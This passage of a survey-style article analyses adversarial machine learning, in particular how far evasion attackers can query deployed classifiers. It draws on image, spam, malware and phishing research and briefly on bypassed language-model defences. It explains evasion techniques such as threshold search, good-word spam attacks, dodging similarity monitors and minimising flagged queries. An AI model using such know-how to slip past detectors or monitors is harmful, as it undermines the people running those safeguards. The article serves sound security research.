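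|---|---|---|
| BIA | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| LGV | 97.1% | 72.4% |
| ATA | 100% | 79.7% |
| SSAH | 95.6% | 19.1% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of queries, because the attackers without access often had training data and knew how the defender trained the model. But they show that the loss varies greatly between methods, so one couldn't predict the second column from the first alone.

The proof also doesn't show which of two defences is better against a weak attacker. Suppose chosen-query attackers defeat defence A 30% of the time and defence B 90% of the time, while observers defeat A 25% of the time and B only 5%. Both defences satisfy the third premise, because neither does worse against the observers. A defender who expects attackers with queries should choose A, but one who is sure to face only observers should choose B. B might be a filter with a weakness that is easy to find by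 probing but very hard to notice in ordinary traffic.

### Defences that failed later

The best-known evidence for the fourth premise comes from research on images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which their designers had claimed were robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

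An obfuscated gradient can make an attack fail without removing the network's mistakes. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change may still cause an error. Athalye and his coauthors attacked such defences by running the complete system, rounding included, and then calculating the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but following it for many steps moves the image towards one that evades the classifier.

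Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six defences that failed completely, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the network is trained on evasions with their correct labels. The attacks had some success against these two, but the results were consistent with the designers' claims.

They also suggest a check that relies on the third premise. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack works better, the white-box test was probably poor.

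Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. By then nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, whereas almost none had in 2017. But many had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. The designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. Tramèr and his coauthors chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. They also don't claim that the underlying techniques are worthless.

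More recent defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90%, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Many researchers in this area still test defences on fixed lists of old attacks, which Nasr and his coauthors consider worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

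This history supports the fourth premise, but it isn't direct evidence for assuming that attackers can query. The designers of all 22 image defences had already assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and Athalye and colleagues kept to the access that each designer had specified. The weakness was in the attacks that the designers tried. A designer who assumes that attackers can't query could still test thoroughly under that assumption, and these results don't show that such a test would be misleading. Athalye and colleagues left out one ICLR defence because its designers claimed only black-box security.

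These designers were overconfident. They knew exactly how their defences worked and still failed to anticipate what an attacker would try. A designer who assumes that attackers will get no answers from the classifier must also predict what they will do, usually with less information.

### What the assumption costs

Preparing a classifier for a strong attacker can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Eykholt and colleagues trained the same image network in two ways and tested both versions on CIFAR-10.

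| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.07% | 2.25% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% |

Adversarial training made the network far more accurate under attack, but it also multiplied the errors on ordinary images by about two and a half. If all errors are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when at least 17.5% of the inputs are attacks of this kind. If an error on an attack does 100 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary image, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. The right choice therefore depends on how common and how harmful such attacks are, which the third premise doesn't specify.

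Eykholt and his coauthors are more concerned about a second drawback. They argue that reviewers expect a defence to protect an isolated model almost perfectly against an attacker who knows about the defence and can query freely, so defences that would help as one layer of a larger system look like failures. Their example is a monitor that raises an alarm when a user sends a series of very similar images. It caught 93 of 100 white-box attacks on the adversarially trained network, but an attacker can avoid it by inserting enough ordinary images between the suspicious ones. By the usual standard, the monitor is a broken defence, even though the attacker now has to send many more queries and guess how far back it checks.

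They don't count how many useful defences reviewers have rejected, so the extent of this problem is unknown, but the reasoning is sound. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson's view that no real system is perfectly secure, and that practical security means increasing the resources an attack requires. A test that only records whether an unrestricted attacker eventually succeeds can't measure that increase.

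Nasr and colleagues do this deliberately, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack takes, as it does in cryptography, but they object to treating a defence as secure on those grounds if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. This is a fair objection to a claim of robustness, but it matters less to a company trying to stop spammers who earn a fraction of a cent per message and would never pay for the cluster.

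### How NIST treats query access

NIST's position is more limited than the four-premise argument. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists five attacker capabilities besides query access: control of the training data, of the model, of the test inputs and of the source code, and "label limit", which concerns whether a poisoner can also set the labels of the examples it plants. It treats the attacker's knowledge separately.

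NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning associates query access with three groups of attacks: black-box evasion; privacy attacks (including extraction) by attackers who don't know the model or its training data; and energy-latency attacks, which disrupt the service and need only black-box access. Its glossary entry for *query access* covers "predictions or generations", so the term applies to chatbots as well as classifiers.

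Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because the attacker needs no knowledge of the system and uses interfaces already available for normal use. This repeats the first premise and has the same limitation, since some systems have no interface that shows an outsider the label. They also say recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That is far below the medians in Lowd and Meek's experiments, where the attacker could only change whole words.

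They treat white-box attacks as a worst-case test and acknowledge that these attacks rest on very strong assumptions. They recommend testing proposed defences with strong adaptive attacks, citing the field's history of weak tests. But they don't tell organisations to assume that every attacker can query, and they decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

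## The argument that attackers rarely get usable answers

The fact that a system serves the public shows only that an attacker can send it something. Critics of the chosen-query model reply that a usable answer takes much more. Against a deployed system, the model holds only under five conditions:

1. The attacker can submit inputs to the classifier.
2. It can build a real object, such as an email or a program, for the input it wants to ask about.
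3. It can see the decision.
4. The decision comes promptly and is truthful.
5. Queries are cheap and draw no attention.

### Inputs that never reach the classifier

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and researchers from companies including Meta and Norton, points out that a model is only one component of a larger system. The paper notes that many network intrusion detectors first compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks and handle matches without machine learning. Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The top layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few posts reach the deep learning models at the bottom.

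A spammer whose post disappears therefore doesn't know which layer removed it. Suppose he is searching for the classifier's boundary by repeated halving when an outer layer starts refusing everything from his account because it posts too often. He reads every refusal as the classifier's "malicious" verdict, so his search converges on a point that isn't on the boundary.

One reply is that the attacker doesn't need to know which component produced the label. The whole system also assigns labels to inputs, so an attack that uses only hard labels can treat it as a single classifier, as long as every layer's decision depends only on the content of the post. If a layer also uses the account's history, the same post can get different labels at different times, and the attacker has no fixed function to query.

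### Feature space and problem space

An attacker sends a classifier real objects, and a feature mapping φ turns each object z into the vector φ(z) that the classifier computes with. The objects make up the problem space, and the vectors make up the feature space. Lowd and Meek's attacker can query vectors directly, but a real attacker has to invert φ to find an object that maps to the vector they want to query.

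Several emails can map to one feature vector. A filter that records only which words are present can't distinguish "cheap pills, no prescription" from "no prescription, cheap pills", so an attacker who tests both wastes a query. Some vectors match no email. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the attacker queried the values 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125 for the feature a. If a counts how often a word appears, no email can have these values. The attacker can learn that the label changes between one occurrence and two, but can't measure the weights any more precisely by this method.

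*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) leaves open how an attacker could invert the feature mapping φ, and knowing φ may not be enough to do so. The paper also points out that some features are outside the attacker's control. A spammer writes the email but can't fully determine its route or arrival time, and mail servers add information along the way.

Features can also depend on each other. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) gives a formal account of attacks on real objects and introduces the term "side-effect features" for features that change only because the attacker had to produce a valid object. Suppose a detector gives each phone app the score 4s − 3c + p and flags scores above 4, where s is 1 if the app sends text messages, c is 1 if it reads and edits the calendar, and p is the number of permissions it requests.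 A fraudulent app sends expensive text messages and copies the user's contacts, so it requests two permissions. Its vector (s, c, p) is (1, 0, 2), which gives a score of 6.

Evasion is harder with a working app than in feature space. In feature space, the attacker only has to change c to 1, which gives (1, 1, 2) and a score of 3. No working app has this vector, because sending messages takes one permission and using the calendar takes two more. Adding a calendar to the real app raises p to 4 and the score to 5, so the detector still flags it. To evade the detector, the attacker must also give up access to the contacts, which leaves (1, 1, 3) and a score of exactly 4. Even this evasion would fail if the threshold were slightly lower.

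The same paper distinguishes two ways of searching for such an app. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker uses the model's gradient to decide which features to change and then looks for real modifications that change them. In a problem-driven search, the attacker modifies the object first and then checks the result, so there is no need to invert φ. Lowd and Meek's test on spam filters came close to a problem-driven search, since their attacker could only swap whole words. When the second condition fails, the attacker loses the theoretical guarantees about the number of queries but may still find an evasion.

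The object must also still serve its purpose, which the classifier's label doesn't measure. A phishing page has to deceive a person after it gets past the detector, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should study whether such pages fool users as much as they fool models.

Some system designs let an attacker query the classifier with feature vectors directly. Eykholt and colleagues describe a test that researchers at the security company Kaspersky ran on its own malware detector. The researchers assumed that the customer's computer extracts the features and uploads only those to the cloud. An attacker can then choose which vectors to upload, and needs a working program only for the final attack.

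### Two errors in the theory

According to Huang and colleagues, the theory of evasion makes evasion look too easy because it assumes that the attacker can freely query points in feature space. It also makes evasion look too hard because it requires the attacker to come close to the lowest possible cost, while a real attacker can stop at the first input that is good enough.

The second error can be large. In the earlier spam example, the email got through with four harmless words added, and the search continued until only two changes were needed. A spammer who doesn't mind four extra words would stop there. Because the number of queries for near-optimal evasion grows at least in proportion to the number of features, Huang and his coauthors suggest asking instead how far an attacker with a fixed number of queries can reduce the changes it has to make.

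This weakens their earlier claim that a high lower bound on the number of queries for near-optimal evasion is significant evidence of security. A classifier might require a trillion queries for the best evasion and ten for an acceptable one.

Which error matters more depends on how much of the input the attacker can change. Spammers can reword an advertisement in many ways, so they may find many versions that still work as advertisements and get past the filter. An attacker who has to send a particular sequence of commands to a server has far fewer alternatives, so the difficulty of building valid inputs is more likely to determine whether the attack succeeds.

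### Decisions that the attacker cannot see

Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine learning system "invisible" if its ordinary users can't readily observe its operation. They may not know whether, when or why the system reacted to them, or what changed as a result. For instance, an intrusion detector on a company network sends its alarms to administrators, who may block a machine hours later or do nothing.

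*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view of intrusion detectors, which it says are not designed for outsiders to query. It considers the most practical attacks to be blind changes to traffic, which need no queries or knowledge of the model. Without labels, an attacker can't even start a binary search and has to guess or prepare the attack on a surrogate model.

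Some attackers get indirect evidence that they have been detected. Eykholt and colleagues give the example of malware that regularly contacts its operator and then stops, which suggests that the defender has found it. But the operator loses an infected machine in getting this one answer, and the answer is ambiguous because the machine's owner may have switched it off.

### Late and unreliable answers

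Delay matters because most query attacks are adaptive. The lowest median in Lowd and Meek's experiments was 9,000 queries. If each answer took a day and the attacker waited for it before sending the next query, 9,000 queries would take almost 25 years. The attacker could send many queries at once, but would then lose the advantage of adapting, which lets it find a threshold among 1,024 values in ten queries.

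The classifier may also change while the attacker waits for answers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep adapting. If an attacker gets one answer a day and the operator retrains the filter every week, the filter will change before the attacker can finish the ten-query search.

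Answers can be wrong as well as late. If each one is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a ten-step binary search gets ten correct answers only 35% of the time. Random errors are still a modest obstacle, because the attacker can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which raises the figure to about 92% and takes 50 queries instead of ten.

Repeating a query doesn't help if the same input gets the same wrong answer every time. Apruzzese and colleagues note that systems other than the classifier may influence the feedback users receive. A social network might remove a post because readers complained about it, even though the classifier had labelled it harmless. Posting it again would probably bring the same complaints, so the attacker would learn what readers tolerate instead of where the classifier's boundary lies.

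### Queries that cost something

A flagged query can hurt an attacker far more than one that gets through. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that a social network might ban a user the first time they try to upload a pornographic image. Under that rule, an attack that makes 600 queries, half of them flagged, uses up 300 accounts. Researchers have designed attacks that trigger fewer flags, but Eykholt and colleagues reply that these still trigger a few hundred, plenty to alert a defender.

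A series of queries may attract attention even if no single query is flagged. Eykholt and his coauthors ran a black-box attack on two versions of an image classifier. The attack took an average of 63 queries against the version with standard training and 72 against the one with adversarial training. These are small numbers, but the queries were nearly identical images sent in quick succession. Their monitor compared each query with the previous 50 to detect similar images, and it stopped the attack in 76 of 100 trials on the first version and 87 of 100 on the second.

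They also tested whether such a monitor would raise false alarms when comparing queries from many users. It found no false matches among 10,000 small images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. This is encouraging, but the data came from research test sets, not customer queries. Customers may upload the same photograph twice or send several frames from one video, which a monitor for similar images might flag.

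The number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who can query freely would probably prefer the third-place team's method, while one who loses an account with every flagged query might prefer the winner's.

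Apruzzese and his coauthors quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He thinks the expensive part of cybercrime is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern, not computing an evasion.

### Evidence from real attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the claim in their paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or deliberately constructed adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system flagged 9,000 samples as uncertain and passed them to human experts.

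Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had used easy tricks known for decades. According to Eykholt and colleagues, these included blurring, cropping and misspelling.

This sample can't settle the question, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. It might include pages from an attacker who used queries to make the smallest possible change, since those pages would end up near the decision boundary, but it would miss pages from an attacker who kept going until the detector was confident that they were harmless. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and his coauthors say they "cannot prove it (yet)".

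The claim about gradients is also narrower than the claim that attackers can't query. The contest teams made hundreds of queries, apparently without computing a gradient. They could do this because the organisers answered promptly and truthfully, so the contest can't show how often criminals get such answers.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could follow much the same strategy as the paper's gradient-based attack by using fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping the best one. This answers the objection about gradients, but the attacker still needs to see the classifier's answers to know which change was best.

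Later papers give the critics less independent support than they appear to. The 2023 and 2026 papers on intrusion detectors both cite work by Apruzzese and others for the view that nobody has identified a real attacker who computes gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys showing that companies have not treated these attacks as urgent. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning. In 2022, researchers asked practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?" *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a quantitative survey, concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than others, but suggests that they might be worth monitoring.

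These surveys are weak evidence about what attackers can do. People who have never thought about an attack are unlikely to notice one, and a successful evasion triggers no alarm. The surveys also all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which many more companies began to offer models that anyone can query.

### What successful attackers had

Eykholt and colleagues instead examine four cases in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three are the Clearview leak, the Proofpoint headers and the Kaspersky test, and the fourth is a fraud against China's tax system. In 2018, two people used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike moving faces. They used a modified phone to feed these directly to a facial recognition system, bypassing the camera. The pair registered a shell company under false identities and issued fake tax invoices. The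 app apparently let them try as often as they liked.

Three of the four systems answered queries by design, and the Clearview leak would have given an attacker a copy to query. This evidence suggests that attackers find a way to get unlimited answers before attempting evasion. Eykholt and his coauthors complain that most published attacks assume the attacker already has this access. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. That imbalance fits their view that reviewers are too lenient with attacks, but it would also arise if good defences were harder to find.

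Four cases can't show how often attackers get answers, especially since only the tax fraud was the work of criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises this objection to the wider literature on "real-world" attacks, much of which comes from the same catalogue. In some cases academics ran the attack without malice, and in others success would not have given a realistic attacker what they wanted.

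The defenders mainly reply that a lack of past attacks doesn't protect a system against future ones. Athalye and colleagues say that defences must withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. Among the critics, Apruzzese and his coauthors accept that nobody can rule out more powerful attackers in the future, and Eykholt's group admits that monitoring can only slow down an attacker who actively probes the model. Such an attacker could also submit ordinary inputs and train a surrogate on the answers. But neither concession means that an attacker can get answers from a system that returns none.

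### Attackers who need few answers

An attacker without usable answers may still succeed, because real attackers may have more freedom than researchers assume. Gilmer and colleagues examined well over 50 papers on defending image classifiers. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture visibly, because the viewers want him to succeed. A spammer can write a new message from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

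They tested how much this freedom helps an attacker, using a well-known defence for a network that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken the defence under the usual rules. They drew a single line at a random angle across each image, leaving the digit readable, and repeated this until the network made a mistake, which took a median of six queries. Another attack, which changed only the background, reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

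In the simplest attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs, unchanged, and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs make this easier. An attacker submitting random images would need about six attempts on average against the adversarially trained network of Eykholt and his coauthors, compared with 14 against the standard network.

This also limits the simulation argument, which shows that an attacker with more access can imitate one with less. The attacker in most image research has more access than a real one, often including the model's parameters, but may send only slightly altered images. A real attacker may be limited to six queries but free to send any image. Neither can imitate the other, so a defence that withstands the research attacker may fail against the real one.

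Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's coauthors, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He thought security depends less on how many errors a classifier makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models. Small changes to images produce errors of this kind. He thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. By the paper's calculation, one defence is worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time.

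## Weaker models of interaction

Many attackers get some answers from a classifier, but not the free, prompt and unlimited answers that the chosen-query model assumes. Weaker models of interaction specify which of these advantages an attacker lacks.

| What the attacker lacks | What it can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | See labels on inputs that others chose (the known-example model) | A bank employee who sees which payments a fraud detector stops |
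| Adaptivity | Choose many inputs, but send them all before seeing any label | A spammer who sends his test emails overnight and checks his mailboxes in the morning |
| Unlimited queries | Query up to a budget | A user of a free service that allows 1,000 calls a day |
| Reliable answers | Get labels that may be wrong, late or out of date | A seller who can't tell whether a filter or a complaint removed his listing |
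| Any feedback | Prepare the attack on a surrogate model, then submit it | A malware author whose target is a company's internal network |

An attacker may lack several of these at once. For example, the spammer in the second row may also have a limited number of accounts.

### A hidden threshold and ten labels

Suppose a classifier gives each input a score between 0 and 1 and labels the input malicious if the score exceeds a secret threshold t. The attacker wants to find t and gets the labels of ten inputs.

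An adaptive attacker halves the range with each query. After ten queries it has confined t to an interval of width 1/1,024.

An attacker who has to send all ten queries at once does best by spacing them evenly, at 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11. From the labels, the attacker then learns which of eleven gaps, each of width 1/11, contains t. Any other spacing would make at least one gap wider than 1/11.

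In the known-example model, the ten inputs are random. If they are drawn from a uniform distribution, they also divide the range into eleven gaps with an average width of 1/11. But the gaps differ in width, and t is more likely to lie in a wide one. The average width of the gap that contains t is (2 − t¹¹ − (1 − t)¹¹)/11, which is almost exactly 2/11 when t is near the middle.

To confine t to 1/1,024 of the range, the adaptive attacker needs ten queries, the batch attacker needs 1,023, and the observer needs about 2,047 examples on average. In this example, losing adaptivity therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by about 100, while losing the choice of inputs as well only doubles that number.

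That comparison assumes that the random inputs are spread uniformly. A good classifier gives most harmless inputs low numbers and most malicious inputs high ones. If no ordinary input falls between 0.2 and 0.8, an observer can collect a million examples and still know only that the threshold t lies in that range. An attacker that can choose its inputs doesn't have this problem, even if it has to send them all in one batch.

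### Why there is no single ranking

The chosen-query attacker can imitate each of these weaker attackers, as long as it can sample the same inputs an observer sees. But two weaker attackers may each be able to do something the other can't.

For example, one attacker has the defender's training data but can't query the classifier, and another can query it but has no data. Suppose the defender sets the threshold t halfway between the highest number of any harmless training example and the lowest number of any malicious one. The first attacker can calculate t exactly if they know this rule, while the second can only narrow it to an interval of length 1/1,024 with ten adaptive queries. If the defender then adjusts t by hand after training to reduce customer complaints, the first attacker can no longer calculate it from the data, but the second attacker's queries work as well as before.

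The models therefore form only a partial order. Fenaux and Kerschbaum deal with such pairs by defining a combined attacker who has both kinds of access and is at least as strong as either. Their 2024 survey reports that an attack called MASSA, which used hard labels and no data, succeeded 99.5% of the time against undefended ImageNet networks. The four attacks that used data and some knowledge of the training process, but no queries, succeeded 19% to 93% of the time. Queries helped attackers more than data did in these experiments, although the threshold example shows that this can't be true of every classifier.

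Another attack in the survey, Pixle, used scores and succeeded 98.5% of the time, slightly less often than MASSA did with hard labels. This is consistent with the rule that scores are at least as useful as hard labels, because the rule is about the best possible attack with each kind of access. Pixle and MASSA are particular methods, and they limit the changes to an image in different ways.

Whether more queries can make up for a lack of adaptivity depends on the function. A batch of 2,000 queries confines the threshold to 1/2,001 of the range, while ten adaptive queries confine it to 1/1,024. For some other functions, no batch of a practical size is enough.

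### Queries in rounds

Many attackers can send several queries at once, wait for the answers and then send more. Each round of k queries divides the remaining interval into k + 1 equal parts, so r rounds reduce an interval of width 1 to a width of 1/(k + 1)ʳ. An attacker with ten queries can split them among rounds in several ways.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Width of the remaining interval |
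|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/243 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/36 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/11 |

The number of query rounds matters most when answers are slow. If each answer takes a day, a ten-step binary search takes ten days, which is too long for a filter that changes every week. But an attacker who sends three queries a day can reach the same precision in five days with 15 queries, and one who sends 31 a day can reach it in two days with 62. Delay protects this filter only if the number of queries an attacker can send at once is also limited.

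Random errors in the answers add queries but needn't add rounds, because the attacker can send the repeats together and take the majority answer.

For some functions, a learner can't make up for having fewer rounds by sending more queries in each one. Fischlin (1998), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Parallelizing Membership and Equivalence Queries*, proves this for learners that may send any polynomial number of queries per round, assuming that one-way functions exist. For any fixed polynomial d(n), there is a class of functions that a learner can identify exactly in d(n) + 1 rounds of membership queries. With only d(n) rounds, no efficient learner can predict these functions even slightly better than by guessing, even if it can also make equivalence queries.

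A chain of passwords shows why a single missing round can matter. Suppose the labels of certain inputs spell out a password, one bit per label. Inputs that begin with this password have labels that spell out a second password, and so on, until the last password unlocks the rest of the function. The learner can get all the bits of one password in a single round, but it needs that password to query for the next one. If it runs out of rounds with one password left to find, it learns nothing about the locked part.

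There is no reason to expect classifiers trained on emails or images to contain such chains, so the theorem doesn't show that a batch limit would protect them. It does rule out a general method for turning adaptive attacks into attacks with fewer rounds.

### The same spam attack with and without feedback

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how much feedback helps a spammer. In a good word attack, the spammer leaves his message unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate email. They tested such attacks on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, trained on the same kind of Hotmail data as the filters in their work on adversarial cost. For each attack, they estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

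Without feedback, the spammer has to guess which words the filter associates with legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made the emails look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Adding the most frequent English words helped, but the spammer needed more than 800 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better, and a spammer can identify them because anyone can collect spam.

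With feedback, the spammer first finds a sign witness, here a pair of emails that differ by one word and have different labels. He then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the email that the filter flags. Any word that gets it through is a good word. A more thorough version also finds words that the filter associates with spam and uses them to measure how strong the good words are. If an email gets through with both a spam word and a good word added, the good word outweighs the spam word. Repeating this comparison identifies the most effective good words.

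| Attack | Words against naive Bayes (queries) | Words against maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent English words, best source | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequent in English but rare in spam, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A spammer with feedback needs fewer than 30 words against either filter, compared with about 150 without it. But 150 is a low estimate, because it uses the best source of English text for each filter. A list based on Reuters news articles was the best against naive Bayes, requiring 112 words, and the worst against maximum entropy, requiring 735. A spammer who didn't know which filter he faced would have done best with a list based on spoken English, which required up to 256 words.

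Feedback also changed which filter was safer. Without feedback, the maximum entropy filter was harder to evade than naive Bayes with word lists from three of the four sources. It also missed 31% less spam when nobody was attacking. Once the spammer could query the filters, maximum entropy became much easier to evade than naive Bayes, because queries revealed its few heavily weighted words. A defender who tested only attacks without feedback could therefore choose the wrong filter for a mail service that spammers can join.

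The simpler query attack hardly needs to be adaptive, because two rounds of queries are enough. In the first round, the spammer can send all the intermediate emails between a legitimate message and a spam message together, then find the adjacent pair with different labels. In the second, he can test every dictionary word at once. Sending queries in batches wastes some of them. Lowd and Meek say that the more thorough version can also run largely in parallel.

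Whether the queries are worth making depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million spam emails through, but think that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

The answers also go out of date when the defender retrains the filter. In one test, adding good words to spam made a naive Bayes filter block 63% less of it and a maximum entropy filter block more than 99% less. After retraining on spam that contained such words, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. How long they stay effective depends on whether the defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that the defender can.

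### The price of a flagged query

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, price flagged queries separately:

cost = c₀ · (all queries) + c_flagged · (flagged queries)

The base price c₀ covers the effort of sending any query, and c_flagged is the additional price of a flag.

The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Binary search is fastest with plenty of eggs, but with one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Searching for a classifier's boundary works the same way, where each flagged query corresponds to a broken egg.

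Suppose the boundary lies in one of 1,024 cells. Binary search takes ten queries. About five of them are flagged on average, and all ten are flagged in the worst case. A scan that starts on the harmless side and moves one cell at a time takes up to 1,023 queries, but at most one is flagged.

An attacker who is allowed two flagged queries can search with far fewer queries than a scan takes. The attacker starts on the harmless side and jumps 45 cells, then 44, then 43, and so on. When the classifier flags a query, the attacker returns to the last unflagged position and scans the cells in between. Each extra jump uses one query but shortens the possible scan by one, so the attacker never needs more than 45 queries. The paper describes a simpler version with equal jumps, which takes at most 64.

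| Flagged queries allowed | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

The attacker's best choice depends on how bad a flag is compared with an ordinary query. If a flag is as bad for the attacker as ten ordinary queries, the attacker should allow three flagged queries, for a worst case equivalent to 19 + 30 = 49 ordinary queries. Scanning one cell at a time is best only if a flag is worse than 978 ordinary queries.

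Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing hard-label attacks on images do not account for this difference. They ran attacks on an ImageNet network and counted a query as flagged if the network assigned it the image's original class. At least half of the queries were flagged in every attack, and 84% were flagged in the Boundary Attack.

A single query that tests whether a new direction is promising is flagged about half the time. Each answer gives at most one bit, so the attacker learns at most about two bits per flagged query. Measuring the distance to the boundary with a scan over 1,024 cells gives ten bits for one flagged query. An attack that relies mainly on measuring distances can therefore avoid many flagged queries. The Boundary Attack is hard to improve this way because it uses only single trials.

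This reverses some of the progress researchers made. An early method called OPT measures many distances and needed 9,731 queries in the test, far more than its successors. Replacing its binary searches with scans cut its flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, fewer than the 953 of the much newer HopSkipJump. But the change also increased its unflagged queries about 350-fold, which is practical only if those queries are almost no burden to the attacker.

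A method called RayS had a better trade-off. Its modified version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but 2 to 3.5 times as many queries in total. RayS looks for changes that don't alter any pixel by much, while the OPT figures use straight-line distance, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original version needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The changes to the pictures were visible but left the content recognisable.

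To estimate how much these flags would hurt an attacker, they looked at the published rules of social networks. Facebook at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. They concluded that one flagged query might hurt an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. At seven flags per account, the modified attack would use 12 accounts and the original 25. If the network closed an account at the first flag, the attacks would use 79 and 172 accounts.

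These penalties are hypothetical, because the detector was a paid service whose customers are expected to submit sexual images, and it did not penalize flagged queries. The objection from Eykholt and colleagues that a few hundred flagged queries would alert any defender clearly applies to the modified OPT attack. It is weaker against an attack with 79 flags spread over 12 accounts, unless the defender compares queries across accounts. An attacker with many different pictures to post would have to repeat the attack and draw more flags for each one, while a spammer who needs only one message can send it millions of times.

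### Working within a small budget

The attacks on images start from one input and search for a nearby input that evades the classifier. An attacker that can make only a few queries might prefer to use them to build a copy of the classifier, which it can then query without limit.

In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) trained a copy of DatumBox, an online service that labels text as subjective or objective. The service's free version allowed 1,000 calls a day. They used ten days' worth of labels on tweets, half for training and half for testing, and the copy disagreed with the service on about 13% of tweets.

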